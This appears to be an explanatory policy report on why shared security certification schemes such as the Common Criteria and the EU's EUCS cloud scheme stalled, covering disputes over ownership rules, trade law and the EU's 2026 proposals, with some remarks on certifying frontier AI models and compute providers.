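# Why multinational security certification schemes stall, and what that predicts for certifying frontier AI models and compute providers

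## What a security certificate is and what states must agree on to share one

A security certificate is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service or organisation meets stated security requirements. Governments ask for certificates for smart cards, firewalls, electricity meters and cloud services. Many run their own certification schemes, so a company that sells in several countries may have to put the same product through several evaluations. Governments have tried for decades to avoid this by sharing certificates, so that a laboratory's work in one country counts in the others. The main attempts are the Common Criteria arrangements for computer products, the European Union's schemes for products and cloud services, and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. Comparisons from outside computing include a 1998 trade agreement between the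 EU and the United States and the certification of aircraft.

The European Commission named the "stalled implementation" of the present certification framework as one of four problems it wanted to solve with *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), its proposal to replace the EU's certification law.

The same difficulty could arise for artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, and a compute provider is a company that supplies the data centres and chips used to train and run AI models. An independent body would certify a model by testing it and formally stating, for example, that it refuses to help with cyberattacks or that its developer guards it against theft. Certifying a provider would involve a similar statement about its data centres and how it runs them.

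### From requirement to certificate

Certification has four steps, which are easiest to see in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. First, someone writes the requirements. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two documents for this. A "protection profile", usually written by a group of users, is a template for a class of products such as databases or smart cards. A "security target" is the vendor's list of its own product's security features. Second, a licensed laboratory, the evaluator, tests the product against the security target. Third, if the product passes, a national certification authority issues the certificate and the product goes on a public list. Fourth, a buyer or regulator relies on the certificate. For instance, the Italian province of Trento once required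 a certificate in its tender for a video surveillance system, according to a 2017 impact assessment circulated by the Council of the European Union.

Evaluators also need accreditation, which is official confirmation that a laboratory or auditor is competent and independent. Under the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), the law behind the EU's schemes, national accreditation bodies accredit evaluators for at most five years at a time, and must restrict, suspend or revoke accreditation if an evaluator stops meeting the conditions.

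Having an authority separate from the evaluator matters. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* gives the example of the terminals into which shoppers type their card PINs. British banks described these as "Common Criteria Evaluated", and a laboratory had evaluated them against a requirement that tampering with one terminal should cost an attacker at least $25,000. But nobody had filed the laboratory's report with GCHQ, the British agency that supervised such laboratories, and the bankers' trade association kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential. Researchers found the two most common models trivial to attack. GCHQ disclaimed responsibility because nobody had certified the terminals.

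Even a proper certificate applies only to what the requirements cover. IBM's 4758, a device for storing encryption keys, was the first product to reach the top grade of an American government standard for such hardware. Anderson and his colleagues then extracted keys from it by attacking its software. The certificate did not cover the software, and most of IBM's customers had not known that.

### Why buyers want certificates at all

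Buyers mostly cannot tell secure products from insecure ones, and markets with this problem tend to fill up with bad products. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970, and the computer scientist Ross Anderson applied it to security in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, called "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000, even though they would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew to be good.

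More than a hundred firewalls, products that filter traffic into a network, competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007), the winners were the ones that were easy to set up and did not annoy their users. Security had little influence because buyers had no way to compare it. They lacked what economists call a signal, something visible that separates good sellers from bad ones, and a certificate can provide one.

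A certificate works only if it costs a good vendor less to get than it costs a bad one, as Anderson and Fuloria point out. A demanding test meets this condition because the maker of a weak product has to fix it before it can pass, but a lax test does not. The seal of TRUSTe, an industry scheme that vouched for websites as harmless, cost dishonest operators less than cleaning up their sites. In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman found that sites carrying the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites picked at random.

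Who pays the evaluator also matters. Under the Orange Book, the US government's standard before the Common Criteria, the government itself examined products it meant to rely on. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory. Anderson argues that this leads vendors to seek the most lenient laboratory. National authorities can withdraw a laboratory's licence, which should keep standards up, but he and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had ever lost one. Anderson is a longtime critic and draws partly on disputes he took part in, so his evidence leans towards failures. But the incentive he describes is real, and it gets stronger when vendors can choose among laboratories in several countries.

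### What an assurance level adds

An assurance level is a grade that tells the buyer how demanding the requirements are and how hard the evaluators looked. The Common Criteria have seven, from EAL1 to EAL7. The European Union uses three:

| Level | Risk the evaluation addresses | Least the evaluators must do | Who issues the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review the technical documentation | An accredited body; some schemes let the supplier declare conformity itself |
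| Substantial | Attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities; test that the security functions work | An accredited body |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | All of the above, plus penetration testing, in which evaluators attack the product themselves | The national authority, or a body acting with its approval |

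The grade reflects how thoroughly a product was tested, and both the EU's law and the Common Criteria state explicitly that it does not measure how secure the product is. Sun and colleagues explain that two products at the same level must pass equally thorough testing but may have different security features, so a product tested to EAL4 can be a worse choice for a particular job than one tested to EAL2. A higher grade means a more secure product only when both products have the same features and those features are the ones the buyer needs.

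### What sharing would save

Suppose a company makes an encrypted router and wants to sell it to public bodies in five countries. Each country has its own certification scheme, and each evaluation costs the company €200,000. Excluding that cost, the company expects a profit of €1.2 million in country A, €600,000 in B, €300,000 in C, €150,000 in D and €100,000 in E.

Five evaluations would cost €1 million, but D and E would bring in less than their certificates cost, so the company certifies only in A, B and C. It spends €600,000 and clears €1.5 million. If the five states accept a single certificate, the company pays €200,000 once, sells in all five and clears €2.15 million. Public bodies in D and E can buy the router for the first time. But two laboratories each lose a €200,000 evaluation, and the company chooses which of the five countries' laboratories gets the remaining one.

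Makers of smart electricity meters had to satisfy three different schemes in Britain, France and Germany, at a total cost of about €1 million, according to the impact assessment from the Council of the European Union. Only one of the biggest German meter companies was going through several certifications to enter other markets, and the rest stayed in the German market. In France, vendors of software for encrypted network connections typically needed a French certificate on top of the international one they already had, which took another six to nine months and cost about €80,000.

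### The four points of agreement

Sharing certificates saves a lot, but it is hard because states must settle four separate matters: what the requirements are, how evaluators test against them, who may test, and what a certificate obliges the other states to accept. They can agree on some of these and not on others.

A certificate's value depends on the requirements the product was tested against. American standards for high-security locks specified how long a lock must resist picking but did not mention "bumping", a technique that uses a cut-down key and a soft hammer to open most high-security locks on the market. A certificate under those standards would give a state no assurance against bumping, however honest the laboratory. Requirements can also cover non-technical matters, such as who owns the supplier and which state's law binds it.

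Testing methods matter more as the assurance level rises. Two competent people who review the same documentation will probably reach similar conclusions, but the result of a penetration test depends on who carries it out. If the testers find nothing, the product may be secure or the testers may have lacked skill, and it is hard for another country to know which.

Governments can quarrel over who may test. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure and favoured French suppliers. The French then wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result, at some harm to road safety, because challenging its own laboratory would have damaged confidence in the whole system. This is Anderson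 and Fuloria's account, and a French official might tell it differently, but it shows how a state that shares certificates can be bound by an evaluation it did not want.

States must also agree on what recognising a certificate obliges them to do. Few agreements allow a product certified in one state to be sold to every buyer in the others without further testing. Certificates under the European Union's schemes are valid in every member state, but the law governing those schemes leaves national security and defence to the states, and certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. A ministry may therefore have to accept a foreign certificate as genuine and still be free to buy a different product.

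### Mutual recognition and a common scheme

States can share certificates in two ways. Under mutual recognition, each keeps its own scheme and agrees to accept the others' certificates without repeating the evaluation. Under a common scheme, one set of requirements and procedures replaces the national ones.

TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a forum of American and European consumer groups, distinguishes mutual recognition from harmonisation and equivalence. Harmonisation merges two standards into one. Equivalence keeps both standards but treats them as the same because they lead to similar results. Mutual recognition is an agreement between countries to accept each other's test results, and it can be based on harmonised rules, equivalent rules, or the importing country's own rules.

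Trade agreements usually take that last and weakest form. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) explains that the importing country keeps its own rules unchanged and accepts only that certain foreign laboratories are competent to test against them. The router company could then use one laboratory but would still have to meet five sets of requirements. If three-fifths of the work is common to all five countries, certification would cost €520,000: €200,000 for the first certificate and €80,000 for each of the other four. That would make D and E worth entering, though the total is still far more than the €200,000 cost of a single certificate.

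States much more rarely accept each other's rules as well. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. In both, the states already had unusually deep economic integration and shared political institutions. Two cases are not much to generalise from, but they suggest that states need shared institutions before they can accept each other's rules.

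Under EU law, once a common European scheme covers a type of product, national schemes for that type stop applying on a fixed date, and member states may not start new ones. Existing certificates remain valid until they expire. At least every five years, officials from the Commission and from two or more other member states review each national authority. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created one such scheme, the EUCC, a European version of the Common Criteria. Every European scheme must also set conditions for mutual recognition with countries outside the EU, so the two methods can be combined.

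Under mutual recognition, a state keeps its own scheme, authority and practices, but it has to take more on trust because it has no power over the foreign laboratories whose work it accepts. Under a common scheme, it helps set the rules and can see how the other authorities work, but it loses a national scheme that it may have spent years building and may think is better than the replacement.

### Three ways to stall

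A shared scheme stalls if states never adopt it, if they adopt it only at low assurance levels, or if it cannot keep up with demand once adopted. Stalling is separate from quality, since TRUSTe's seal was worse than useless even though it did not stall.

In the plainest case, officials draft a scheme, sometimes for years, but it is never adopted and no certificates are issued. *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) describes several points at which EU member states can stop a draft. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts the scheme and the Commission adopts it, but only after a committee of member states has given an opinion, so the committee can block a scheme by never giving one. If the committee rejects the draft, the Commission can amend it or appeal to a second committee, whose rejection is final.

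Wide adoption of a certification scheme helps companies little if it covers only low-level evaluations and buyers require more. Under the main international Common Criteria arrangement, states recognise one another's certificates only up to an agreed limit. If a product has passed harder tests, the other members still accept the results only up to that limit, as Germany's federal information security office, the BSI, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Suppose the five countries in the router example share only a basic evaluation, which accounts for €40,000 of the €200,000 cost of a full one, and their public bodies all insist on the full one. Each further country then costs the company €160,000 instead of €200,000. D, with its expected profit of €150,000, is still not worth entering, and neither is E.

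A scheme can have the right members and the right levels and still fall behind because it has too few people or too slow a process. The Council of the European Union's 2017 document gives one to two years as the time needed for an EAL4 certificate, and by then the vendor has often released a newer version. Queues add to the delay. If laboratories can finish 40 evaluations a year and 60 products apply each year, then after three years 60 products are waiting, and a new applicant waits a year and a half before its evaluation starts. This kind of stall is the hardest to see from outside because the scheme is in force and keeps issuing certificates. It shows in the waiting time and in the age of the certified version when its certificate arrives.

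## The EU cloud certification scheme, 2019 to 2025

On 9 December 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA to write a common certification scheme for cloud services (storage, computing power and software that customers rent over the internet) to replace security rules that differed between member states. ENISA expected to finish the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services, or EUCS, by the end of 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CSA Virtual Summit*. By October 2025 the Commission had not adopted it. The member states had spent most of that time arguing about whether a certificate should depend on who owns the provider and which country's laws apply to it.

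### How a draft becomes a scheme

ENISA drafted the EUCS with a working group. The agency chose twenty members from industry, including cloud providers, their customers and evaluators, and about a dozen people from accreditation bodies and member states joined them. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which includes officials from the national certification authorities, then gives an opinion on the draft. After that, the Commission turns it into an implementing act, a regulation that fills in the details of an existing law without a vote in the European Parliament, and submits it to a committee of member states, which can block it.

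The EUCS never reached that committee, so no government had to cast a formal vote against it. *Cyber certification to remain on hold despite Polish effort* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in January 2025 the expert group had still not given its opinion on the scheme. The same governments send people to both the expert group and the committee, so strong objections in the group were a fair warning of what would happen in the committee.

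### Three drafts

ENISA's *EUCS* (2020), a draft released for public comment, used the three assurance levels of the Cybersecurity Act. Its security requirements came largely from C5, a catalogue of criteria from Germany's BSI for auditing cloud providers, and to a lesser extent from SecNumCloud, the scheme run by the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. To address foreign law, the draft required providers to publish where they stored and processed data and which law applied, so that customers could judge for themselves. ENISA called the scheme a "technical tool" and placed no limits on location or applicable law.

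According to *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025), France, Germany, Italy and Spain circulated a paper in 2021 on making certified services immune to non-EU law. After the public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA to write such a rule for the scheme's highest level.

The result was ENISA's *EUCS* (2023), a draft from May of that year. It split the "high" level in two. CS-EL3 was for mission-critical data, and CS-EL4 was for data whose loss could harm public order, public safety, human life or health, or intellectual property. A new Annex J set out four groups of requirements:

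- **EU law first.** At every level, the law of a member state had to govern customer contracts, and only EU courts or arbitrators could settle disputes. From CS-EL3 the provider also had to assess its exposure to foreign laws and promise customers to consider only those investigation requests that rest on EU or member-state law. At CS-EL4 it had to put measures in place to make sure it kept that promise.
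- **Location.** At CS-EL3 the provider had to offer at least one option that kept everything in the EU. At CS-EL4 everything had to be there, apart from listed support work and a few exceptional cases, and customers could ask for an option without the exceptions.
- **Staff and suppliers.** From CS-EL3, people outside the EU could reach customer data only under the eye of a vetted employee inside it.
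- **Ownership.** At CS-EL4 the provider's registered office and global headquarters had to be in a member state, and no company from outside the EU could have effective control of it.

ENISA took the term "effective control" from EU merger law, where it means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, even without a majority of the shares. An American investor with 30% of the shares and a veto over the budget could therefore disqualify a European provider. Many small American shareholders probably would not, if none of them had decisive influence.

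The March 2024 draft dropped Annex J and went back to a single "high" level. According to Eckhardt and Hoffmann, only the rule on contract law and the duty to disclose locations remained.

| | December 2020 | May 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Basic, substantial, high | CS-EL1, CS-EL2, and "high" split into CS-EL3 and CS-EL4 | Basic, substantial, high |
| Customer contracts | Provider discloses the applicable law | Member-state law and EU courts, at all levels | Member-state law and EU courts, at all levels |
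| Location of data | Provider discloses it | All-EU option at CS-EL3; EU only, with narrow exceptions, at CS-EL4 | Provider discloses it |
| Ownership | No requirement | EU headquarters and no outside control at CS-EL4 | No requirement |
| Highest level open to a US-owned provider | High | CS-EL3 | High |

The technical requirements progressed much more easily. While the drafts were still being revised, ENISA passed most of these requirements to the European standards bodies to turn into a technical specification. That specification, listed in iTeh Standards' *Three-level approach for a set of cybersecurity requirements for cloud services* (2024), came out in April 2024, the same spring the scheme stalled.

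### A US-owned provider under each draft

A company headquartered in Virginia could run data centres in Frankfurt and Dublin through a wholly owned Irish subsidiary and pass every technical test.

Under the 2020 draft, a cloud provider can reach the "high" assurance level. On location and jurisdiction, the draft requires only that the provider publish where its data centres and support staff are and which law applies to it.

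Under the 2023 draft, a US-owned cloud provider can reach CS-EL3 with some work. It can move its customer contracts under Irish law, offer an option that keeps all data in the EU, and have a vetted employee in Europe watch whenever an engineer in the United States accesses a customer's system, with the power to stop any action in real time. The provider must also promise to consider only investigation requests made under EU or member-state law. However, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges providers with ties to the United States, under certain conditions, to hand over data they control even when it is stored abroad. If an American court orders the parent company to produce a customer's emails from Dublin, the company must break either its promise or American law. In its notes to the draft, ENISA envisaged that a foreign government would go through a member state instead, for example by requesting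 legal assistance, but the provider cannot make a foreign government do that.

Under the draft, an American company with its global headquarters in Virginia could not qualify for CS-EL4. Giving its Irish subsidiary a separate board would not help, because the headquarters would still be in Virginia and the parent would still have control. A joint venture with a European partner would also fail if the American company shared control, since the draft ruled out joint control and control by veto. The company could license its software to a European-controlled operator that applied for the certificate in its own name, provided the licence gave the company no decisive influence over the operator.

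Under the 2024 draft the company is back at "high", the top level, after dropping to the second and returning without moving any of its servers.

### Why a voluntary certificate mattered

A European scheme causes overlapping national schemes to lapse, so the new one put France's SecNumCloud at risk. SecNumCloud requires providers to be based in the EU and restricts foreign ownership, and since 2021 French public institutions have had to follow related rules when buying cloud services. Germany's C5 also overlapped with the new scheme, but Germany had less to lose because ENISA had based its security requirements largely on C5.

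The May 2023 draft would have let France extend its approach to the whole EU. The March 2024 draft instead threatened to replace SecNumCloud with a scheme that had no ownership rules. The Cybersecurity Act leaves room for national schemes that protect national security, but Eckhardt and Hoffmann interpret national security as covering only threats to the state itself. On that reading, France could probably keep special rules for its defence ministry but would struggle to justify them for a regional hospital.

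SecNumCloud stayed in place as long as there was no EU scheme, so France was better off with a stalemate than with the 2024 draft. A stalemate was also better than the 2023 draft for the governments that opposed ownership rules. Neither side therefore had much reason to give way, and the delay mostly hurt providers and customers.

The certificate could also become compulsory. NIS 2, the EU's 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, lets member states require "essential" and "important" entities to use certified products and services (Skadden, *Latest draft of the European cybersecurity certification scheme*, 2023). Essential entities include public administrations and energy, transport, finance and health companies, while important ones include postal services, food companies and manufacturers. The Commission can impose a similar duty on whole categories of these entities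 if it finds their cybersecurity inadequate. Germany's draft law of July 2024 would have let its interior ministry impose such a duty by order.

If a member state had required CS-EL4 for its hospitals, every provider under American control would have lost that market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 65% of the European cloud market in 2024, and European providers held 15%. ENISA's description of CS-EL4 data went well beyond state secrets to include medical secrets, privacy and trade secrets, and nearly every company has trade secrets. Supporters said the ownership rules would affect only a small, very sensitive part of the market, but a cautious regulator could have read the draft much more broadly.

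### Who wanted what

Italy, Spain and, at least at first, Germany sided with France. Their main argument was that keeping data in Europe does not protect it if the company holding it answers to a foreign government. They were worried about American intelligence agencies, and also about China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. French companies also had a commercial interest, because they had spent heavily to meet SecNumCloud's requirements.

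Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden objected in a joint paper in July 2022. After the May 2023 draft, the Netherlands led a group of twelve, which argued that the rules would shut out too many companies and bring politics into a technical scheme. The Dutch government had already said in 2021 that politicians should make this kind of choice. Bômont notes that the Netherlands and Poland had agreements with the big American providers, but she also reports a security motive among the Baltic and eastern European states. Russian hackers attack them regularly, and they want the best ready-made protection they can buy, which is often American. They may see American court orders as a smaller risk than Russian attacks.

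European cloud companies mostly wanted the ownership rules. Eighteen providers and users, including OVHcloud, Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and the French electricity company EDF, argued for them in a letter published as Global Security Mag's *EUCS* (2024). Their best point was that the certificate would mislead buyers if the scheme ignored foreign law. A hospital that sees the highest European certificate will tend to assume that its data is safe, including from foreign governments. They also warned that if each country's procurement officers wrote their own ownership rules, the EU would get back the patchwork that the scheme was supposed to remove. Several signatories sell cloud services and would have gained from the rules, but that does not make the point about labels wrong.

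Financial companies took the other side. In FESE's *Joint Associations' Letter* (2024), the associations of European stock exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories welcomed the removal of what they called "non-technical requirements". The Association of German Banks signed a similar letter in June 2024 with 25 other industry groups. These firms buy cloud services and do not compete with American providers, so their opposition is harder to explain as protecting their own sales. Thirteen associations of cloud providers and users had argued in December 2022 that Europe should widen its choice of cloud technology, not narrow it, according to Agence Europe's *Industry concerned about ENISA's proposed cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services* (2022).

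American business had the most to lose from the headquarters and ownership requirements. AmCham EU, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, called them discriminatory in its position paper *Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2023). BSA, a lobby for the global software industry, told Kroet that what matters is how well a provider protects data, not where the data or the company is.

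### Is exposure to foreign law a security property?

Keeping data confidential is hard to separate from the question of which government a provider answers to, although BSA's argument assumes the two are separate. Suppose a hospital in Lyon keeps its patient records with the Virginia company. If a criminal breaks in and copies them, or an American court orders the company to hand them over, someone the hospital never authorised reads the records. The Cybersecurity Act supports this view, since it asks schemes to protect data against unauthorised access and disclosure and defines a cyber threat as almost any event or action that could harm a system or its users. A foreign government can also affect whether a service keeps running. In May 2025, reports suggested that Microsoft had suspended the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, although the company's president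 denied cutting off the court.

The exposure is real, and buyers can reasonably care about it. It is less clear that the certificate should cover it, or that ownership is the right thing to measure.

A provider's ownership does not fully determine which laws apply to it. Eckhardt and Hoffmann cite the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who argues that a European provider that also operates in the United States may still have to answer requests from American authorities. Annex J did not bar a CS-EL4 provider from selling other services there. The provider would have needed measures to keep such requests from being considered, but an American court could still put pressure on its American business. The European companies claimed in their letter only that European control would reduce this exposure, which is fair, but a customer could easily take a CS-EL4 certificate to mean full immunity.

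Critics also say that ownership rules could make data less safe from ordinary attackers. Customers might have to leave a mature American service for a weaker European one. Keeping everything in Europe could mean more data centres to defend, with too few skilled people to run them, and could make it harder to share threat information across borders. These are predictions, and they matter little for customers who can use an equally good European provider.

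Encryption partly solves this problem. If the hospital encrypts its records and keeps the keys, the provider can hand over only scrambled data. This works well for storage but much less well when the provider's computers have to process the records, because they usually need to decrypt them first.

The levels could also mislead buyers. CS-EL3 and CS-EL4 involved the same technical testing, and ENISA wrote that the higher level "mostly adds requirements related to the effective control" of the provider. A buyer comparing services at the two levels would naturally have concluded that evaluators had tested the CS-EL4 service more rigorously, when the main difference was who controlled the company.

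Evaluators could not easily have judged that difference anyway. ENISA noted that they typically lack the legal and financial skills to do so. In the introduction to Annex J, it gave the job to a government authority and left the evaluator to check that the authority had approved the provider. Further on, it gave the job to the bodies that issue "high" certificates, so the draft did not settle who would decide the scheme's most disputed question.

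The split would have let a bank buy a CS-EL3 service, with the full technical testing and no ownership rule. But CS-EL4 sat above it on the same scale, so a regulator unsure which to require would have been tempted to choose the higher level. Two separate statements, one about technical security and one about foreign control, would have given buyers more information and let each regulator decide which it needed.

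Eckhardt and Hoffmann also argue that the Commission could not lawfully have used an implementing act to adopt headquarters and ownership rules that reshape the cloud market. Under EU case law, an implementing act may fill in details, but the essential political choices belong to the legislature. In their view, these rules are such a choice. Their argument is persuasive, and it would apply even if exposure to foreign law were plainly a matter of security.

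### The trade-law objection

In June 2023 the American ambassador to the World Trade Organization (WTO) raised the scheme there, arguing that the EU had promised foreign cloud companies fair access to its public contracts. The WTO's agreement on services (GATS) contains a similar principle, national treatment, which forbids a state to treat foreign services worse than comparable domestic ones. It binds a state only in the sectors where the state has accepted it. Eckhardt and Hoffmann assume, without settling the matter, that the EU has accepted it for cloud services. If so, a rule that only companies with European headquarters can reach the top level looks like a clear breach. Supporters can answer that the certificate is voluntary, but that answer is weaker once a state makes the certificate compulsory under NIS 2.

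The stronger reply relies on the exceptions in GATS, which allow measures necessary to protect public order or privacy, as long as they are not disguised protectionism. A measure is necessary if no less restrictive one would reasonably achieve the same purpose. American companies would point to disclosure, encryption, and ENISA's own 2020 draft, which had no ownership rules. The EU would have to show that none of these alternatives deals with a court order under the CLOUD Act. It could probably do so for the most sensitive data that a provider has to process unencrypted, but would have a much harder time with ordinary trade secrets.

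GATS also has a security exception, which lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests in wartime or in an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine rejected Russia's claim that each state alone can judge whether the exception applies, but accepted Russia's measures. In 2022 another panel found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify because there was no emergency comparable to war. The EU would therefore have to argue that its relations with the United States, or the wider international situation, amounted to an emergency, and ordinary political and economic disagreements would not be enough.

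A WTO case over the EUCS may never be brought. The United States has blocked appeals at the WTO, and states tend to avoid asking it to rule on each other's security measures. The US government also restricts where its own most sensitive cloud data may be held, under its FedRAMP programme. Critics of the EUCS answer that the two schemes are not equivalent, because FedRAMP admits foreign companies even at its highest level. Governments probably worried more about retaliation against European companies abroad than about losing at the WTO.

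### The withdrawal and after

The expert group was due to approve the 2024 draft on 16 April, but French opposition stopped it. The draft returned to the agenda for 18 June, then dropped off again the weekend before the meeting. Stieffatre reported in *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* that the Commission had not yet said how far member states could add their own criteria to the scheme. By then, France had given up on including ownership rules in the EUCS and was fighting to keep SecNumCloud alongside it. The Commission was still drafting its guidance in early July, Stieffatre reported in *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain*, and Europe's aerospace and defence industry association was asking for the stricter top level to return.

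In September 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, urged the Commission to speed up. Poland took over the Council presidency in January 2025 and made cybersecurity a priority, but people close to the talks expected no progress before a review of the Cybersecurity Act. The Commission had requested two other schemes since 2019. It had adopted the EUCC, for computer products, while the one for 5G networks was still in progress.

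The two camps moved somewhat closer during 2025. Donald Trump, back in office, threatened to use Europe's dependence on American technology in trade disputes. Members of the Dutch parliament proposed that at least 30% of government computing should run on Dutch or European clouds, and Denmark, another of the original objectors, announced that it would start moving government systems off Microsoft. France and its allies, meanwhile, could see that ownership rules would help European providers less than they had hoped, because the big American companies were already selling "sovereign" regional clouds that formally met European specifications. Bômont thought these changes left room for a modest compromise.

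By then the Commission was looking for a way around the dispute. In April 2025 it opened a consultation on revising the Cybersecurity Act, and it considered writing "non-technical risk factors" into the law itself. In 2026 it proposed judging ownership separately from technical security.

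## The EU's 2026 proposals to judge ownership separately from security

The Commission now wants the EUCS to go back to being a technical certificate, and a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to settle when public bodies may buy cloud services from foreign-owned companies. It proposed that law on 3 June 2026. In January it had also proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to deal with risky suppliers of equipment and software.

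The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) argues that certification can handle technical criteria but is "not suited for addressing sovereignty concerns". Opponents of the ownership rules had made much the same argument for years. The new route also meets Eckhardt and Hoffmann's legal objection, because Parliament and the Council would make the political choice themselves instead of leaving it to an implementing act. Governments would find it no easier to agree, though, because four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can still block a law in the Council.

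### The four levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) define four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. Despite the name, the levels mostly grade how independent a service is from foreign companies and governments, and only partly how thoroughly it has been tested.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
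|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control from outside the EU | Allowed, with one condition on the owner's home state | Allowed, with safeguards against the owner and its government | Barred, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country | Barred |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the customer asks otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data in the EU, without exception |
| Staff | Outside support allowed, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens | EU citizens |
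| Foreign-owned software | No general rule | Code audits of security-relevant parts, and a plan for replacing the software | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development |
| Proof of cybersecurity | Provider shows that it meets state-of-the-art standards | EU cloud certificate, at least "substantial" | EU cloud certificate, at least "substantial" | EU cloud certificate, "high" |

To meet level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its owner's home state does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The Commission names no country, but China has had such a rule since 2021, so Chinese-controlled providers would probably fail even the lowest level.

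At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that neither its owner nor a foreign government can read customer data, interrupt or degrade the service, or make the provider apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. The levels cover software but not hardware, so a European provider could fill its data centres with American chips and still reach level 4.

### Who checks the provider

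At level 1 the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. A national authority reviews the evidence, except that statements from small and medium-sized companies are accepted in every member state without review.

From level 2 upwards, the provider chooses and pays an independent auditor. The auditor may not sell the provider related services for a year before or after the audit, take a fee that depends on the result, or have audited the same provider under the act in the previous ten years. These rules address some of Anderson's complaints about evaluators paid by vendors. But while the Cybersecurity Act requires its evaluators to be accredited, the new act's article on audits requires only "proven" expertise and objectivity, although the Commission could add stricter rules later.

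The audit report then goes to the authority of the member state where the provider has its main establishment. The authority has 60 days to examine it and, if satisfied, sends a draft decision to the other states' authorities, which have another 60 days to object. If none objects, the service counts as recognised throughout the EU about four months after the application. If an objector and the first authority cannot agree, the objector can take the case to the Commission, whose decision binds both. An auditor reviews each service every year.

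This is mutual recognition with an arbiter. The first authority has a lot of influence because other states see the file only after it has decided. Large American providers often run their European business from Ireland, one of the states that objected to ownership rules in 2022. An Irish authority might be as strict as a French one, but the French authority would have no power over the audit and would have to find a fault in the Irish authority's file. Eurosmart (2026), a security industry association, is already asking for assessment methods that are comparable across the Union.

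### Who decides which level a public body needs

Each member state would carry out a risk assessment within a year of the act's entry into force and then at least every two years. In it, the state would list the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as energy, health, justice and defence, and assign each one to level 2, 3 or 4. The EU's institutions would do the same for their own activities. Every other public body would have to buy at level 1 or above. A body that has to change provider because of an assessment would have at most twelve months to do so.

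Public bodies could set aside these rules if no recognised service meets their need, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much. Private companies in critical sectors could run similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require some of them to.

The Commission would write the method for the assessments and could overrule a state that picked the wrong level. Either step would require an implementing act, so a committee of member states would vote on it, as with the EUCS. The rules for this committee would favour the Commission more than the EUCS rules do. If the committee gave no opinion, the Commission could generally adopt the act unless at least fourteen of the 27 governments opposed it.

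Most public-sector demand sits at levels 1 and 2, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, and the Commission expects levels 3 and 4 to be necessary only "in some specific cases". If that is right, the most heated dispute over the EUCS concerned a small part of the public market. But the 27 governments have not yet done the assessments that will determine how large that part is.

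The Commission's impact assessment assumed what percentage of use cases would need each level. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) records that this internal review board rejected the assessment twice before approving it in May. In the second rejection, the board noted that staff had acknowledged choosing some assumptions arbitrarily, and that these seemed to drive the results. When it approved the third version, it still wanted a better discussion of how representative the percentages were.

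### Recognising a third country at level 3

A company under foreign control can reach level 3 only if the Commission has recognised the country that controls it. The country must meet six conditions:

1. The EU has formally found that it protects personal data adequately.
2. It cannot use its control over a provider to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law.
3. It cannot make a provider degrade or cut off a service, or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
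4. It does not obstruct the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
5. Its market is open to European cloud services.
6. It gives European providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The last two are trade terms that have nothing to do with whether data is safe, and they give the Commission something to bargain with.

The United States would struggle to meet the second condition because of the CLOUD Act, and the third because American sanctions bind American companies. Its June 2026 export order on AI models raises doubts about the fourth. Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, conceded that American companies would find the highest levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

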